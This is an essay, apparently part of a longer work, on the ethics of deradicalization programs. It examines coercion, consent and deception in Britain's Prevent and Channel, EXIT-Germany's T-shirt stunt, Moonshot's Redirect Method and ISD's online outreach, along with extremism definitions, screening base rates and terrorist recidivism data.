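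Waldron also objected that Locke's argument shows why persecution is a waste of the persecutor's time but not how it wrongs the victim. If someone invented a form of pressure that reliably changed beliefs, Locke's main argument would give no reason to object to it.

Waldron's criticism seems right, and it means that a program's failure to convince people cannot be the only objection to it. Locke's replies to Proast are more useful for judging modern programs. They suggest asking whether a program penalizes people for refusing to listen or for disagreeing, and whether the penalty stops once they have listened.

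### Compulsory sessions in Britain

Britain's Desistance and Disengagement Programme resembles what Proast had in mind. People who have been involved in terrorism meet one to one with specialists for mentoring, practical help and discussions of theology or ideology. The programme started in October 2016 with people on probation after terrorism-related convictions. The Home Office's *Factsheet* (2025) reports 63 participants in 2017–18 and 186 in 2024–25.

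The program is mandatory for some people. Someone on probation who fails to engage with it risks going back to prison. The authorities can also require people to attend sessions under two kinds of order, and anyone who fails to attend may be prosecuted. One kind restricts people whose risk the authorities cannot manage effectively through prosecution. The other is for people reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism abroad.

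The main defense of these rules is that pressure to attend differs from pressure to believe. Courts also send drunk drivers to safety courses, and a driver who completes the course has complied even if he still thinks he drives well after drinking. The UN Human Rights Committee also accepts some compulsory exposure to ideas. Its general comment allows public schools to teach the history of religions and ethics if they do so neutrally and objectively.

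This defense is strong when applied to people on probation, who are still serving a sentence and have no right to serve it in the community without conditions. Regular meetings with a mentor are a fairly light condition. The defense is weaker when applied to someone under an order based on suspicions that no court has tested, since his baseline is closer to that of any other citizen.

Compulsory theology is also harder to justify than compulsory mentoring. Under the general comment, public schools that teach a particular religion must offer exemptions or alternatives. That rule protects parents and children, but an adult who faces prison for not attending has at least as good a claim to an alternative. A program could require him to see a mentor but let him decline the religious discussions.

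The defense also depends on what counts as taking part. The factsheet mentions prosecution for failure to *attend* but recall to prison for failure to *engage*, and it does not define engagement. Staff can easily record attendance, but engagement might mean answering questions politely or beginning to change one's views. If a participant does not know which is required, his safest course is to pretend to be persuaded.

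Nothing in the factsheet makes agreement a condition of staying out of prison. But the program aims partly to move people away from terrorist ideology, and it runs alongside official assessments of their risk, so a participant may reasonably suspect that his opinions will count against him. Clear rules could remove much of this suspicion by letting him disagree or keep his views to himself without penalty, and by setting an end date that doesn't depend on whether the specialist thinks he has changed.

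### Whether Channel is voluntary

Prevent is the British government's program for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism. Teachers, doctors, relatives and others can refer someone to the police, who may pass the case to a panel called Channel. The panel can offer mentoring, religious guidance or help with education and careers. In the year to March 2024, 57 percent of the people referred were under 18, according to Rights & Security International's *Caught in the Web*.

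The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) describes Channel as "voluntary and consent based", with a parent or guardian consenting for anyone under 18. Someone who declines may get other help from the local authority, and the police manage any risk. The police can also transfer a case to a Police-Led Partnership if the risk increases. These partnerships handle people who are unsuitable for Channel and use many of the same approaches.

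Rights & Security International, a human rights organization, argues that these partnerships make consent meaningless, because "'consent' is not consent if the authorities intend to take action regardless". According to its analysis of police guidance, officers can set one up if a person refuses Channel or if the officers would rather not ask. The partnership is supposed to have the same members the Channel panel would have had, and the person may never learn of it.

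Families have made a similar complaint to Prevent Watch, a campaign group that has supported about 800 people. The group reports in *Why the Channel programme ... is the junk food of public safety* that families often call Channel "voluntary in name only" and fear what might happen to their children if they refuse. People who seek help from an anti-Prevent group are probably unhappier with the program than most. The group also says that many people who are offered Channel refuse it.

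The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a person can turn down a mentor but not the attention of the police. Whether that attention is a penalty for refusing depends on what the police would have done if nobody had offered him Channel. Suppose a teenager has been asking how to build a bomb. The police would probably watch him whether or not he accepted a mentor, so watching him doesn't penalize a refusal. But if they watch another teenager only because his parents said no, they are penalizing the refusal, and parents who say yes to avoid this have not freely consented.

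The criticism is strongest when a partnership goes beyond monitoring. If officials arrange for someone to try to change a teenager's views after he has refused this, they override his decision, and if they hide it from him, they also deceive him. The Home Office could answer much of the criticism by limiting what happens after a refusal to managing a specific risk. It could also tell families what will follow a refusal before asking for their consent. Families may otherwise have little idea, because Prevent operates where there may be no suspected crime.

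### Counseling people held without trial

Requiring people to attend counseling is nearly the same as requiring them to agree with it when their detention has no fixed end, as in Singapore's compulsory program for people held without trial. Even without a rule requiring agreement, a detainee who knows that officials will consider his state of mind when deciding whether to release him has a strong reason to agree with the counselor, or to say that he does.

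Whether the prospect of release is an offer or a threat depends on whether the government is justified in holding the detainee. If it has no good case against him, he should already be free, and making him change his beliefs to get out is like the slave owner's proposal. If he would help to bomb an embassy, the government may be justified in holding him while the danger lasts. It can then tell him that he will go home when he is no longer dangerous, without threatening to take away anything he is entitled to.

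A trial is the usual way to find out which of these is true. Without one, the officials who say a man is dangerous also decide when he no longer is.

South Korea extended the same uncertainty to people who had been tried. Kim writes that a 1975 law let the authorities hold unconverted prisoners indefinitely after their sentences ended. Before that, prisoners with fixed terms could refuse to convert and wait for their terms to end.

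Supporters of Singapore's program can fairly say that detention with counseling is better than detention without it, and many detainees may benefit from talking to the religious teachers. That justifies offering counseling, but not making it compulsory or letting a detainee's release depend on what he says there. An independent body could decide on release based on what he did, whom he worked with and what he could still do, while the counselors kept their conversations confidential. If he kept seeing his counselor under those conditions, his attendance would be much better evidence that he wanted to be there.

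## Open argument, deception and control of information

A counselor can wrong a detainee without pressuring him, for example by misquoting a text that the detainee cannot read. A person who is free to walk away is protected from coercion, but he can still be deceived.

The most respectful way to change someone's mind is to give them reasons they can assess. If a cleric explains what a verse says and how other scholars read it, a prisoner can check the explanation and disagree with it. An appeal to emotion can be just as fair. When a former neo-Nazi describes a man he put in the hospital, a listener who has done the same may feel ashamed, which is a fitting response. The appeal would be unfair if the speaker had invented the victim.

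Deception means trying to give someone a false belief. It does not require a false statement, since a true remark or a picture can also mislead. A person who controls what someone else can hear may not need to deceive him, because he can reach false conclusions from true information when something important is missing. What Lifton called milieu control, in Chinese prisons, was an extreme case of this control.

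Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment instead of giving them reasons they can assess. Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative, and this affects how we should judge real programs.

### Two accounts of manipulation

In "Manipulative Actions" (1996), the American philosopher Robert Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. A belief should fit the evidence, a desire should fit the person's reasons, and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from those settings, for instance by making him feel guilty about something that was not his fault. The relevant settings are the ones the influencer himself considers ideal for the other person. A preacher who warns of hell therefore manipulates his congregation if he has lost his faith and wants donations,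 but not if he is sincere, even if there is no hell.

In "Online Manipulation" (2019), the technology ethicists Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator interferes with how a person makes decisions, typically by exploiting a weakness, and the person is unaware of this and could not easily find out. Someone manipulated in this way thinks he has simply made up his mind, unlike someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint and knows why he is doing it.

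The two accounts differ on influence that is unfair but visible. Suppose a man tells his comrades he is leaving, and they list everything they have done for him until he feels he owes them his life. He can see they are exaggerating, but he feels guilty anyway. Noggle would call this manipulation if the comrades know the guilt is out of proportion. Susser and colleagues would not, because the comrades have hidden nothing.

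Noggle's account and the hidden-influence account also disagree about influence that is hidden but sincere. An official might secretly arrange what someone sees online because he believes it will lead that person to the truth. Since he is trying to improve the person's beliefs by his own standards, he may not be a manipulator on Noggle's account. This makes Noggle's account hard to apply to deradicalization programs, since most people who run one presumably believe in it. The hidden-influence account is more practical because outsiders can check what a target was able to find out. But the influence must also exploit a weakness, because if secrecy were enough, a counselor who privately plans to save an awkward subject for last would be manipulating his client.

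### The T-shirts at Gera

On August 6, 2011, visitors to Rock for Germany, a festival that the far-right National Democratic Party held in Gera, received free T-shirts with a skull and the words "Hardcore Rebels". The design came off in the first wash, revealing a message that began "What your T-shirt can do, you also can do" and offered EXIT-Germany's help in leaving right-wing extremism.

EXIT-Germany had spent about a year on the plan. Wichmann describes how staff wrote to the festival's organizer, posing as a sympathizer with an invented biography who wanted to support the cause without going public. They made excuses when the organizer suggested meeting. They put ordinary shirts at the top of the two boxes in case anyone checked, and prepared an old fake profile in a neo-Nazi forum so they could follow the reactions.

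Both accounts would class the treatment of the organizer as manipulation. He believed in a donor who did not exist, and so helped advertise a service that works against his movement. The visitors were deceived much less. They thought the shirts were ordinary until they washed them and found a truthful message about who was offering what, so anyone deciding whether to call EXIT-Germany already knew about the trick.

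Wichmann says requests for help tripled afterward but gives neither the numbers nor the period. EXIT-Germany takes on about 30 cases a year, so a tripling over a few weeks could mean only a handful of extra callers. More than a hundred foreign media outlets also covered the stunt, and some callers had probably read about it without owning one of the 250 shirts. On the far right, a text message warning about the "fake" went around within a day. Some people praised the idea, while others suggested burning the shirts.

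### Ads for people who search for extremist material

The Redirect Method uses ordinary online advertising. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, and the British firm Moonshot piloted it in 2015 and 2016. The Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method (TRM)* (2023), an entry in a European Union collection of practices, lists the method's three parts: search terms that suggest a risk, ads that appear when someone searches for one of those terms, and the content the ads link to. Moonshot mostly uses existing videos, including some that were not made to counter extremism.

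Moonshot ran the Redirect Method in Canada from February 2019 to March 2020 with government funding. Its *Redirect Method Canada* (2021) reproduces an ad aimed at people searching for "Prepare for race war". The headline was "Threats to your identity. Should you be worried?" and the text below it began "Find out more and decide for yourself."

A searcher could see that this was an ad and that it led to YouTube, but he could not learn from it that his search had marked him as a person at risk, that the government was paying, or that somebody had chosen the videos to change his mind. In one respect he could decide for himself, because the ad appeared above the ordinary results and removed none of them. But a person invited to decide for himself would not normally expect the people behind the invitation to have an answer in mind.

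The Los Angeles Times' *Effort to stem online extremism accidentally pushed people toward an anarchist* (2021) describes the original idea as a bait-and-switch. Moonshot says its method differs from bait-and-switch advertising because it offers content that responds to what people were looking for. The reason it gives is that people soon leave when they find something very different, which concerns keeping their attention rather than being honest with them. Recruiters could equally have used the titles of some early playlists, such as "The Truth About Jihad" and "Fight for Your Culture?"

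If Moonshot's staff think the videos are honest, then on Noggle's account we can object to little except misleading titles. On Susser and colleagues' account, the hidden purpose is a problem in itself, and we still have to ask whether the ads exploit a weakness. Moonshot suggested that future ads could address the particular challenges Canadians aged 25 to 34 face. Such an ad might help a lonely or unemployed reader or take advantage of him, and he could better judge which if he knew who wrote it.

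The data on how people responded are mostly click counts. RSIS (2016), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that the eight-week pilot drew more than 320,000 people to the videos, with a click rate three times the typical one. Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein evaluated the method for the RAND Corporation in 2018. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019), they found that people clicked on 3.2 percent of the ads about jihadism and 2.2 percent of those about the far right, compared with an average of 3.2 percent for advertising campaigns in general. People watched for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist. RAND could not show whether anyone's beliefs or behavior had changed.

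In Canada, the ads appeared 171,382 times and received 2,583 clicks, or about 1.5 percent. The videos had 3,960 views totaling 58 hours, an average of less than a minute per view. A viewer can close a video in that time, and one who keeps watching may be doing so out of contempt.

RAND suggested adding a phone number or link to the ads so viewers could signal their interest or reach a counselor. This would improve the evidence and make the ads' purpose plainer. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* describes a similar "get-help" feature that Facebook has tried, which directs people who enter neo-Nazi search terms to organizations that help people leave the movement.

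Secrecy can also wrong the people whose words a campaign uses. In late 2020, Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that fights antisemitism, used a video by Justin King, who appears online as a Southern gun owner called Beau. More than 600 people who had searched for armed groups may have watched it. After an anonymous complaint, Moonshot admitted that its vetting had missed parts of King's past, including a prison sentence and writing in support of anarchism. King told the Los Angeles Times that he was not an extremist. Nobody had asked for his consent, and he worried that his face had been shown to people Moonshot thought could be violent. Asking him first would have addressed that objection and might have revealed his past.

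An advertiser can only add to a page of search results, but the company that runs the search engine can also bury or remove results. YouTube has since built features of the Redirect Method into its own service. If a platform promotes counter-messages and also hides the arguments they answer, its users hear one side without knowing what is missing. When the company publishes a rule against recruitment videos, users can at least know what kind of material it removes. Secretly burying lawful arguments would be closer to milieu control, although users, unlike Lifton's prisoners, can still look elsewhere.

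### Private messages from strangers

*One to One Online Interventions* (Frenett and Dow, 2016) describes a 2015 pilot by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank in London. Ten former extremists wrote individually to people on Facebook who seemed drawn to violent movements. Five of the ten had belonged to the far right in North America and five to Islamist groups in Britain. ISD created new accounts for them and let them use pseudonyms.

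Project staff monitored these accounts, partly so they could act if someone threatened violence. Frenett and Dow do not mention telling recipients that others could read the conversation. When some people in Britain seemed about to travel to Syria, staff also gave their names to police contacts in the Channel program.

The former extremists in the pilot sent 76 messages, and recipients saw more than 60 percent of them. Of those who saw a message, 59 percent reacted, but this figure includes people who only blocked the sender or changed their privacy settings. One man replied that he needed no help, and the sender did not press him. A week later, the man asked for help. The pilot was too short to measure lasting changes in belief.

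ISD then ran a larger trial with funding from Facebook. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) reports that ISD found more than 42,000 accounts that engaged with pages popular among extremists and used software to pick out those with violent or dehumanizing language. Staff reviewed a sample by hand and selected 814 people. Counselors and survivors of extremist violence joined the former extremists in sending messages. They contacted 569 people, of whom 112 replied and 76 exchanged at least five messages.

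Eight of these conversations, or about 1.4 percent of all the people contacted, showed signs of a possible positive effect. These signs included a wish to continue the conversation offline, which does not mean that anyone had changed their mind. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* found that researchers reported success less often for online challenges to violent ideologies than for education, job training and social activities, but the underlying studies had serious weaknesses.

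A former extremist who uses his own name and tells his own story is persuading openly. A pseudonym can be justified because former comrades may threaten him, and everything he says about his life may still be true. But the person receiving his messages cannot check the story and cares whether it happened. One recipient told an anonymous sender, "You are hiding behind a name," and refused to talk to him.

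The undisclosed monitoring is harder to defend than the pseudonyms. A recipient might confide something to a man who had been through the same experience without knowing that staff with police contacts were reading it. Therapists may also have to report a threat of violence, but they can tell clients this at the start, and ISD's senders could have done the same.

### Whether deception reaches people that open appeals cannot

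A serious argument for mild deception is that it may get people information that others are keeping from them. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, notes that programs still struggle to reach people who rarely come into contact with offline prevention work. EXIT-Germany could hardly have opened a stall at a neo-Nazi festival. The movement also works to discredit leaving. Wichmann found more than 39 far-right songs on the subject, some of which threaten to kill people who leave. In such a setting, the movement itself controls much of what its members hear.

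None of these projects compared a deceptive approach with an open one, so nobody knows how much the deception added. EXIT-Germany has also reached the far right openly. In 2014 it turned a neo-Nazi march in the Bavarian town of Wunsiedel into a fundraiser for itself, with 10 euros pledged for every meter the marchers walked. It kept the plan secret until the day of the march, when it put up banners along the route and marked the running total on the road. EXIT-Germany says four of the 250 marchers later contacted it and left the movement.

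ISD's trials suggest that concealment may help start a conversation but not sustain it. In the pilot, accounts with pseudonyms got slightly more responses than those with real names, but their conversations seemed less likely to last. Davey and colleagues found that conversations were most likely to continue when the sender replied immediately, took a casual or meditative tone, and discussed extremism explicitly. The senders also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about concealment. Sustaining conversations still matters, because leaving a movement takes much longer than reading one message. A person who calls EXIT-Germany also has to trust its promise of confidentiality, and a reputation for trickery could make that harder.

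A trick seems defensible if it only delivers an honest message, ends before the person has to decide anything, and gets past someone who would block an open approach. The shirts meet these conditions for the visitors. The Canadian ads fail the third, because nobody was in a position to keep Moonshot from openly approaching a man alone at his computer. An ad that named its sponsor and purpose would have appeared on the same screen, though fewer people might have clicked on it.

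### Whether the target would object

Another way to judge a hidden method is to ask whether the target would object on learning how it worked. The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a related test in *Lying* (1978), asking whether a liar could justify the lie publicly to reasonable people. Asking about the target instead keeps attention on the person the method affects.

The test gives useful answers in some of these cases. Most people, whatever their politics, would probably be angry to learn that strangers had been reading a private conversation. The answer is less clear for the Redirect Method. Many people expect ads to follow their searches and might not care, but some would mind that a firm working with the government had counted extremist searches by postal area, including as few as three searches in one area.

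But whether people later approve of a method may depend on whether it worked on them. One former neo-Nazi told EXIT-Germany that the T-shirt stunt had been sensational, but by then he had left the movement. Father Simon, Lifton's one lasting convert, likewise defended his captors. If later approval were enough to justify a method, thought reform would be acceptable whenever it succeeded completely.

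Conversely, some people object for reasons unrelated to the method. The organizer in Gera would presumably have objected to an honest leaflet from EXIT-Germany too. We could test whether the deception bothered him by asking how he would feel if neo-Nazis smuggled a message into an anti-racist group's T-shirts. If he would approve, his complaint is about who used the trick.

People may also stop objecting to hidden influence because they are used to it. A user who doesn't object to targeted ads may have concluded that he cannot avoid them, which is different from agreeing to them.

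The test is more reliable if evaluators ask people before anyone tries to change their minds, and describe the method without saying whose cause it serves. Otherwise, a majority may approve of tricks it expects only an unpopular minority to face. ISD could ask Facebook users whether a charity's staff may secretly read their private conversations with a stranger, and a chatbot company could ask users whether its system may argue for a view without disclosing that aim.

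## Which beliefs a program may target

Even an honest counselor who pressures no one may be trying to change a belief that is none of the state's business. Programs can target a plan to commit violence, a belief that justifies violence, a false factual belief, or an unpopular opinion.

Ali Harbi Ali had all four. In October 2021 he stabbed Sir David Amess, a British member of Parliament, to death at a meeting with constituents. Anderson (2025) examined the case in *Lessons for Prevent* as the government's interim commissioner for Prevent. Ali told police his radicalization began in 2014. Islamic State attracted him with its theology, its attempt to build a state and what he called the "truthfulness" of its propaganda. He bought the knife in 2016, after Parliament voted to bomb the group in Syria, and scouted for a victim in 2021.

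| Target | In Ali's case | Who else has it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unpopular opinion** | Muslims should have an Islamic state | People who want a caliphate but reject violence |
| **False factual belief** | Islamic State's propaganda is true | People who believe propaganda but would hurt nobody |
| **Belief that justifies violence** | Politicians who voted for the bombing may be killed | People who approve of attacks but would never carry one out |
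| **Plan to commit violence** | A knife, scouting trips and a chosen victim | Only people preparing an attack |

A program that targets the plan concerns very few people. One that targets the opinion concerns many more, nearly all of them peaceful.

### The rule against acting on opinions

The usual liberal view is that the state may act on unlawful conduct but not on opinion. Clutterbuck (2015), in *Deradicalization Programs and Counterterrorism*, writes that people may hold and express views others find distasteful or even unacceptable, as long as they act lawfully. Under this rule, British police can still act before an attack, because preparing a terrorist act is already a crime in Britain.

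One argument for the rule is that officials cannot see what people think. *Freedom of Thought in the UK* (2021) quotes an English chief justice who said in 1477 that "the thought of man is not triable", because not even the Devil knows it. Ali's school referred him to Prevent in 2014, and he hid his true beliefs when he met the mentor officials had chosen. Another argument is that a government allowed to act on opinions can treat opposition to itself as a problem to cure.

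European human rights law is usually read as giving absolute protection to what a person thinks and weaker protection to how they express it. Roberts (2019) challenges the idea that the law draws such a clear line. The line can be hard to draw in counseling, for example, because a mentor may try to talk someone out of a belief without punishing them for it.

Under this rule, governments can still argue in public. A health ministry can publish evidence about vaccines, for example, because it is addressing everyone. The rule applies when officials single out people for their opinions and then penalize, monitor or try to correct them.

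Conduct can also matter before it is unlawful. Ali owned his knife for five years, and buying a knife is not in itself a crime. According to Clutterbuck, Amsterdam's police have been responsible since 2007 for "preparatory actions", whether or not these are unlawful, while the city government handles ideological radicalization. This keeps the police focused on what people do. But the city also set up systems to detect individual cases of radicalization, so a person could still come to official attention for his ideas.

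### The ideas behind violence

Critics of the rule say it ignores the ideas that lead people to violence. British ministers concluded in 2011 that Prevent had not confronted "the extremist ideology at the heart of the threat", and extended it to non-violent extremism. William Shawcross, who reviewed the program for the government in 2023, wanted every referral to have an identifiable ideological element. Ali's decision to target a member of Parliament would be hard to explain without mentioning what he believed about the bombing of Syria.

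But as with counseling in prison, this is a reason to challenge the belief that violence is justified, not the opinions held alongside it. Anderson points out that someone may believe the Great Replacement theory, which holds that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants, and still refuse to harm anyone.

An independent commission on British counterterrorism, chaired by the former judge Sir Declan Morgan, found no evidence that radicalization predicts whether a person will become a terrorist, 3FM reported. An ideology can contribute to many attacks and still be a poor predictor, because so many people hold it without acting on it.

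Programs can reasonably answer violent ideas openly and offer a conversation to someone who defends killing, but they have less reason to treat a whole body of opinion as an early stage of terrorism. Anderson is persuaded by the view that speech and beliefs short of violence are better handled through education and community policy than through counterterrorism.

### Definitions of extremism and Xinjiang's lists

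The number of opinions a program targets depends on how officials define extremism. According to Clutterbuck, the United States government has defined violent extremists as people who support or commit ideologically motivated violence to further political goals. Someone who only wants an unpopular policy does not meet that definition.

England's definition, in use since March 2024, is wider. It covers promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn parliamentary democracy, or to create conditions in which others can do so. A person can meet it without supporting violence, but the consequences are limited because extremism is not part of any criminal offense. Government departments use the definition to avoid giving extremists funding, a platform or legitimacy.

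In Xinjiang, being labelled an extremist could lead to detention. OHCHR quotes from a 2017 regulation that prohibits 15 "primary expressions of extremification" and from a list of 75 signs that local authorities had reportedly been distributing since December 2014. The signs included big beards on young and middle-aged men, and suddenly giving up drinking and smoking while avoiding people who had not. Others included resisting football and singing competitions, refusing to watch normal films, and resisting "government propaganda" or "current policies and regulations". Breaking family planning rules could also count as extremism, so a couple with too many children risked re-education as well as the ordinary penalty.

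OHCHR objects that Chinese law and policy consistently omit the word "violent" when referring to extremism, while UN documents on the subject include it. Dropping the word allows officials to treat a religious choice as extremism, and extremism as terrorism. One definition in the 2017 regulation does mention advocating violence. But officials who rely on the lists can treat someone as an extremist for having a beard or refusing to watch television, without any evidence that the person supports violence.

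Restoring the word "violent" would not be enough, because officials could relabel the same list as signs of *violent* extremism. They would also need evidence that a sign is connected to violence. Some recruits to militant groups probably do give up alcohol, but people also give it up for their health, their marriages or ordinary piety. A sign such as resisting current policies describes dissent and is not even ostensibly about violence.

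### Channel and people who have committed no crime

Britain's Channel program also deals with people who have committed no crime. It aims to support people susceptible to radicalization before they become terrorists or support terrorism. Public bodies such as schools and hospitals have a legal duty to consider this risk. The police may refer someone to a Channel panel only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. The panel, which includes local officials and usually health and education staff, then decides whether to adopt the case.

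The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) counts 8,778 referrals to Prevent in the year to March 2025, 27 percent more than the year before. Panels discussed 1,727 of them and adopted 1,472 as cases.

| Type of concern | Referrals | Adopted by Channel | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No ideology** | 4,917 | 330 | 7% |
| **Extreme right-wing** | 1,798 | 612 | 34% |
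| **Islamist** | 870 | 226 | 26% |
| **All referrals, including other types** | 8,778 | 1,472 | 17% |

The adoption figure cannot be compared with the previous year's 512, because the Home Office now counts a case when the panel adopts it instead of when the person consents. Referrals have kept rising, reaching a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025 (Rennolds, 2026, *Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*).

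The panels clearly don't take on everyone who worries a teacher. But a referral still does some harm even when the panel doesn't take the case. The police generally keep the data for six years after closing a case, and more than a third of the people referred in 2024–25 whose age was known were between 11 and 15. Anderson notes that taking part in Channel does not show up on employment checks, which limits the harm, but a family might still have reason to object.

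Anderson explains that, in law, holding an extreme ideology is neither necessary nor sufficient for entering Prevent or Channel. The hardest cases are people who seem drawn to violence but have no clear ideology. Axel Rudakubana's school referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, and each time the police closed the case before it reached a panel. In July 2024 he murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, with no clear ideological motive.

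Before that attack, Shawcross had argued that people with mixed or unclear ideologies were of doubtful relevance to counterterrorism. He knew of no terrorist attack in Britain by such a person. Anderson observes that, on this reasoning, Ali belonged in Prevent and Rudakubana did not. Anderson recommended keeping the program open to people with a fascination for extreme violence. Their attacks resemble terrorism, and officials often cannot tell at referral, and sometimes even at trial, whether someone has an ideology.

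Counterterrorism police worried that more of these cases would stretch their resources and make it harder to detect real terrorist threats, but the government accepted the recommendation in June 2026. The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026) cites guidance that "a clear identifiable ideology is not mandatory" for making or adopting a referral.

In one respect, this brings Channel closer to the liberal rule. A boy's obsession with school massacres is not a political opinion, and a panel can arrange mental health care or help at school without correcting his politics. But requiring an ideology at least made officials say what kind of terrorism they feared. Without it, a panel could regard almost any troubled teenager as vulnerable. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) warned in November that panels were discussing more borderline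 cases, which makes inconsistent decisions more likely. Officials should have to show evidence of an interest in violence in place of an ideology.

### Screening a million people

Acting before any offense also requires predicting who will commit one, which is hard because so few people do. Suppose a government screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 will turn violent. Its test correctly flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

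| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Will turn violent** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Will not turn violent** | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 flag in 557 is right. A flagged person is about 18 times as likely to turn violent as the average person, but that risk is still very small because the base rate is only 1 in 10,000. For half of the flags to be right, the test would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 11,000, instead of one in 20.

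If the government tried to correct the beliefs of everyone the test flagged, it would correct more than 550 people who were never going to hurt anyone for each person who was. It therefore has to choose a response it could justify to those 550. They might reasonably tolerate being offered a conversation they can decline. A compulsory course would be much harder to justify to them, and no government could justify locking them up.

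Some of the other 550 may also benefit from losing a false or hateful belief, but a government that might include them for that reason would no longer be aiming to prevent violence. The same reason would apply to everyone who holds the belief, including people the test never flagged. A government that wants to correct beliefs for their holders' own good has to defend that aim without relying on the urgency of stopping a terrorist.

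If one of the ten people the test missed kills someone, the public will want to know why nobody acted, and officials will be tempted to flag people on weaker evidence. That would catch a few more attackers but cause many more false alarms. The Home Office thinks public awareness after the Southport attack may partly explain the recent increase in adopted cases.

Unlike the government in this example, Channel does not screen the whole population. A case usually begins after something has worried a teacher or police officer, and several people then check the case. A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If the government gave everyone it had flagged a second, equally accurate test with independent errors, about 2,581 people would still be flagged, 81 of them correctly, or 1 in 32. But a panel that relies on the same school report as the police may repeat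 their mistake. Anderson says that even among people referred to Prevent, only a tiny proportion will go on to engage in terrorism.

The government is now moving somewhat closer to screening. The Home Office is testing ways to use data from social media and other platforms to spot people at risk of radicalization. It is also working with technology companies to find people who may engage with illegal terrorist material and offer them voluntary support before they commit an offense. People at risk make up a much smaller share of a whole platform's users than of the people a teacher already has reason to worry about, which makes false alarms more likely. A search for people trying to find bomb-making instructions should produce far fewer false alarms than a search for people who are angry about immigration, and it comes closer to targeting conduct.

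### If opponents applied the rule

People most readily accept a rule about dangerous beliefs when they expect officials to apply it to someone else. We can correct for this with a role-reversal test, in which we state the rule without naming any cause and consider whether we would accept it if our political opponents were in power and applied it sincerely.

People with opposing politics can easily accept the same rule against preparing violence. A nationalist and an environmentalist, for example, can both agree that the police should stop anyone building a bomb, including someone on their own side. Xinjiang's lists of signs of extremism would not get the same agreement, because a Communist official would hardly accept a religious government that treated shaving, drinking and resisting current policies as signs of extremism.

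The test is harder to apply to Prevent's categories. Prevent has had 16 since April 2024, including Islamist, extreme right-wing, left-wing, anarchist and environmental extremism. Anderson notes that their definitions often, but not always, make clear that only violent forms of the ideology are of interest. Suppose an environmental campaigner wants schools to refer a boy who says that immigration is ruining the country. She should ask whether she would accept a government hostile to climate protest referring her daughter for saying that oil companies are ruining the planet. If not, she should object to the boy's referral too. She could still consistently support offering either child a mentor if the child praised a massacre.

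England's definition of extremism works less well because it relies partly on the word "intolerance". A government hostile to religion could call a church's teaching on marriage intolerant, and a devout government could say the same of a campaign to close religious schools. The definition also requires an aim such as destroying fundamental rights, but political opponents disagree about which rights are fundamental. This vagueness is tolerable when a department is deciding which groups to fund, but it would be a serious defect in a rule for deciding whose beliefs to correct.

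One can also ask the people who expect to be targeted. Critics have long accused Prevent of targeting Muslims, and in 2024 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination called on Britain to withdraw the legal duty on public bodies. Yet in research published in 2020, 80 percent of British Muslims who heard a neutral explanation of Prevent supported it, some with reservations, compared with 85 percent of the wider public. This is evidence that many of them found its stated aims fair, but it is weaker evidence about how teachers and police apply the program, since 56 percent had not heard of it before.

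The test allows some powers that a bad government could abuse, because a test that ruled them all out would also rule out laws against murder. A rule can also pass the test and be inaccurate. For example, a search for people fascinated by massacres favors no political side, but it could flag thousands of harmless teenagers.

The test applies to false factual beliefs too, because officials' opinions about the facts depend on who is in power, even though the facts do not. Locke similarly said that every ruler believes his own religion is true. A person who wants the state to single out people for correction when they are wrong has to imagine being singled out by a government that is sincerely mistaken. He could probably accept that government publishing its case for everyone to read and answer, but he would have much more reason to object if it sent someone to change his mind.

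## What counts as success and how it is measured

A deradicalization program can aim at the right beliefs and treat people fairly without changing anyone. Its staff may still report a high success rate, because most terrorism offenders are never convicted of terrorism again, with or without a program.

### How often people return to terrorism

Belgian courts convicted more than 650 people of terrorism offenses between 2006 and 2024. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) tracked 407 of them through the national criminal record. It left out 208 people convicted in their absence, because some had probably died or left the country, and a few dozen others with missing or unreliable dates. By November 2024, 76 of the 407 (18.7 percent) had a new conviction of some kind, most often for a traffic offense. Only ten (2.5 percent) had a new conviction for terrorism.

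A program that enrolled all 407 and did nothing for them could still have announced that 97 percent of its graduates had stayed out of terrorism. An American program could have said much the same, since *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* (Hodwitz, 2021) found that 11 of 354 people released after convictions for terrorism-related offenses, or 3.1 percent, had reoffended. According to Vande Velde and Mine, most studies put terrorist recidivism between 1 and 5 percent.

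The true rates are probably higher. The police miss some offenses, and the Belgian records don't include prison release dates. The median sentence was about five years, so many people had little chance to reoffend during much of the study. None of the 80 people convicted in 2022 or later had a new conviction, even for a traffic offense, which the researchers attribute to delays in the courts and record-keeping.

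Rates also tend to rise the longer researchers follow people. An earlier round of the Belgian research, which ended in 2020, found a terrorist recidivism rate of 1.1 percent, and the American figure was 1.6 percent in 2018. Part of the Belgian increase came from leaving out people convicted in their absence, and part came from four more years of data. A program that publishes its results two years after its graduates go home will therefore look better than an identical one that waits ten years.

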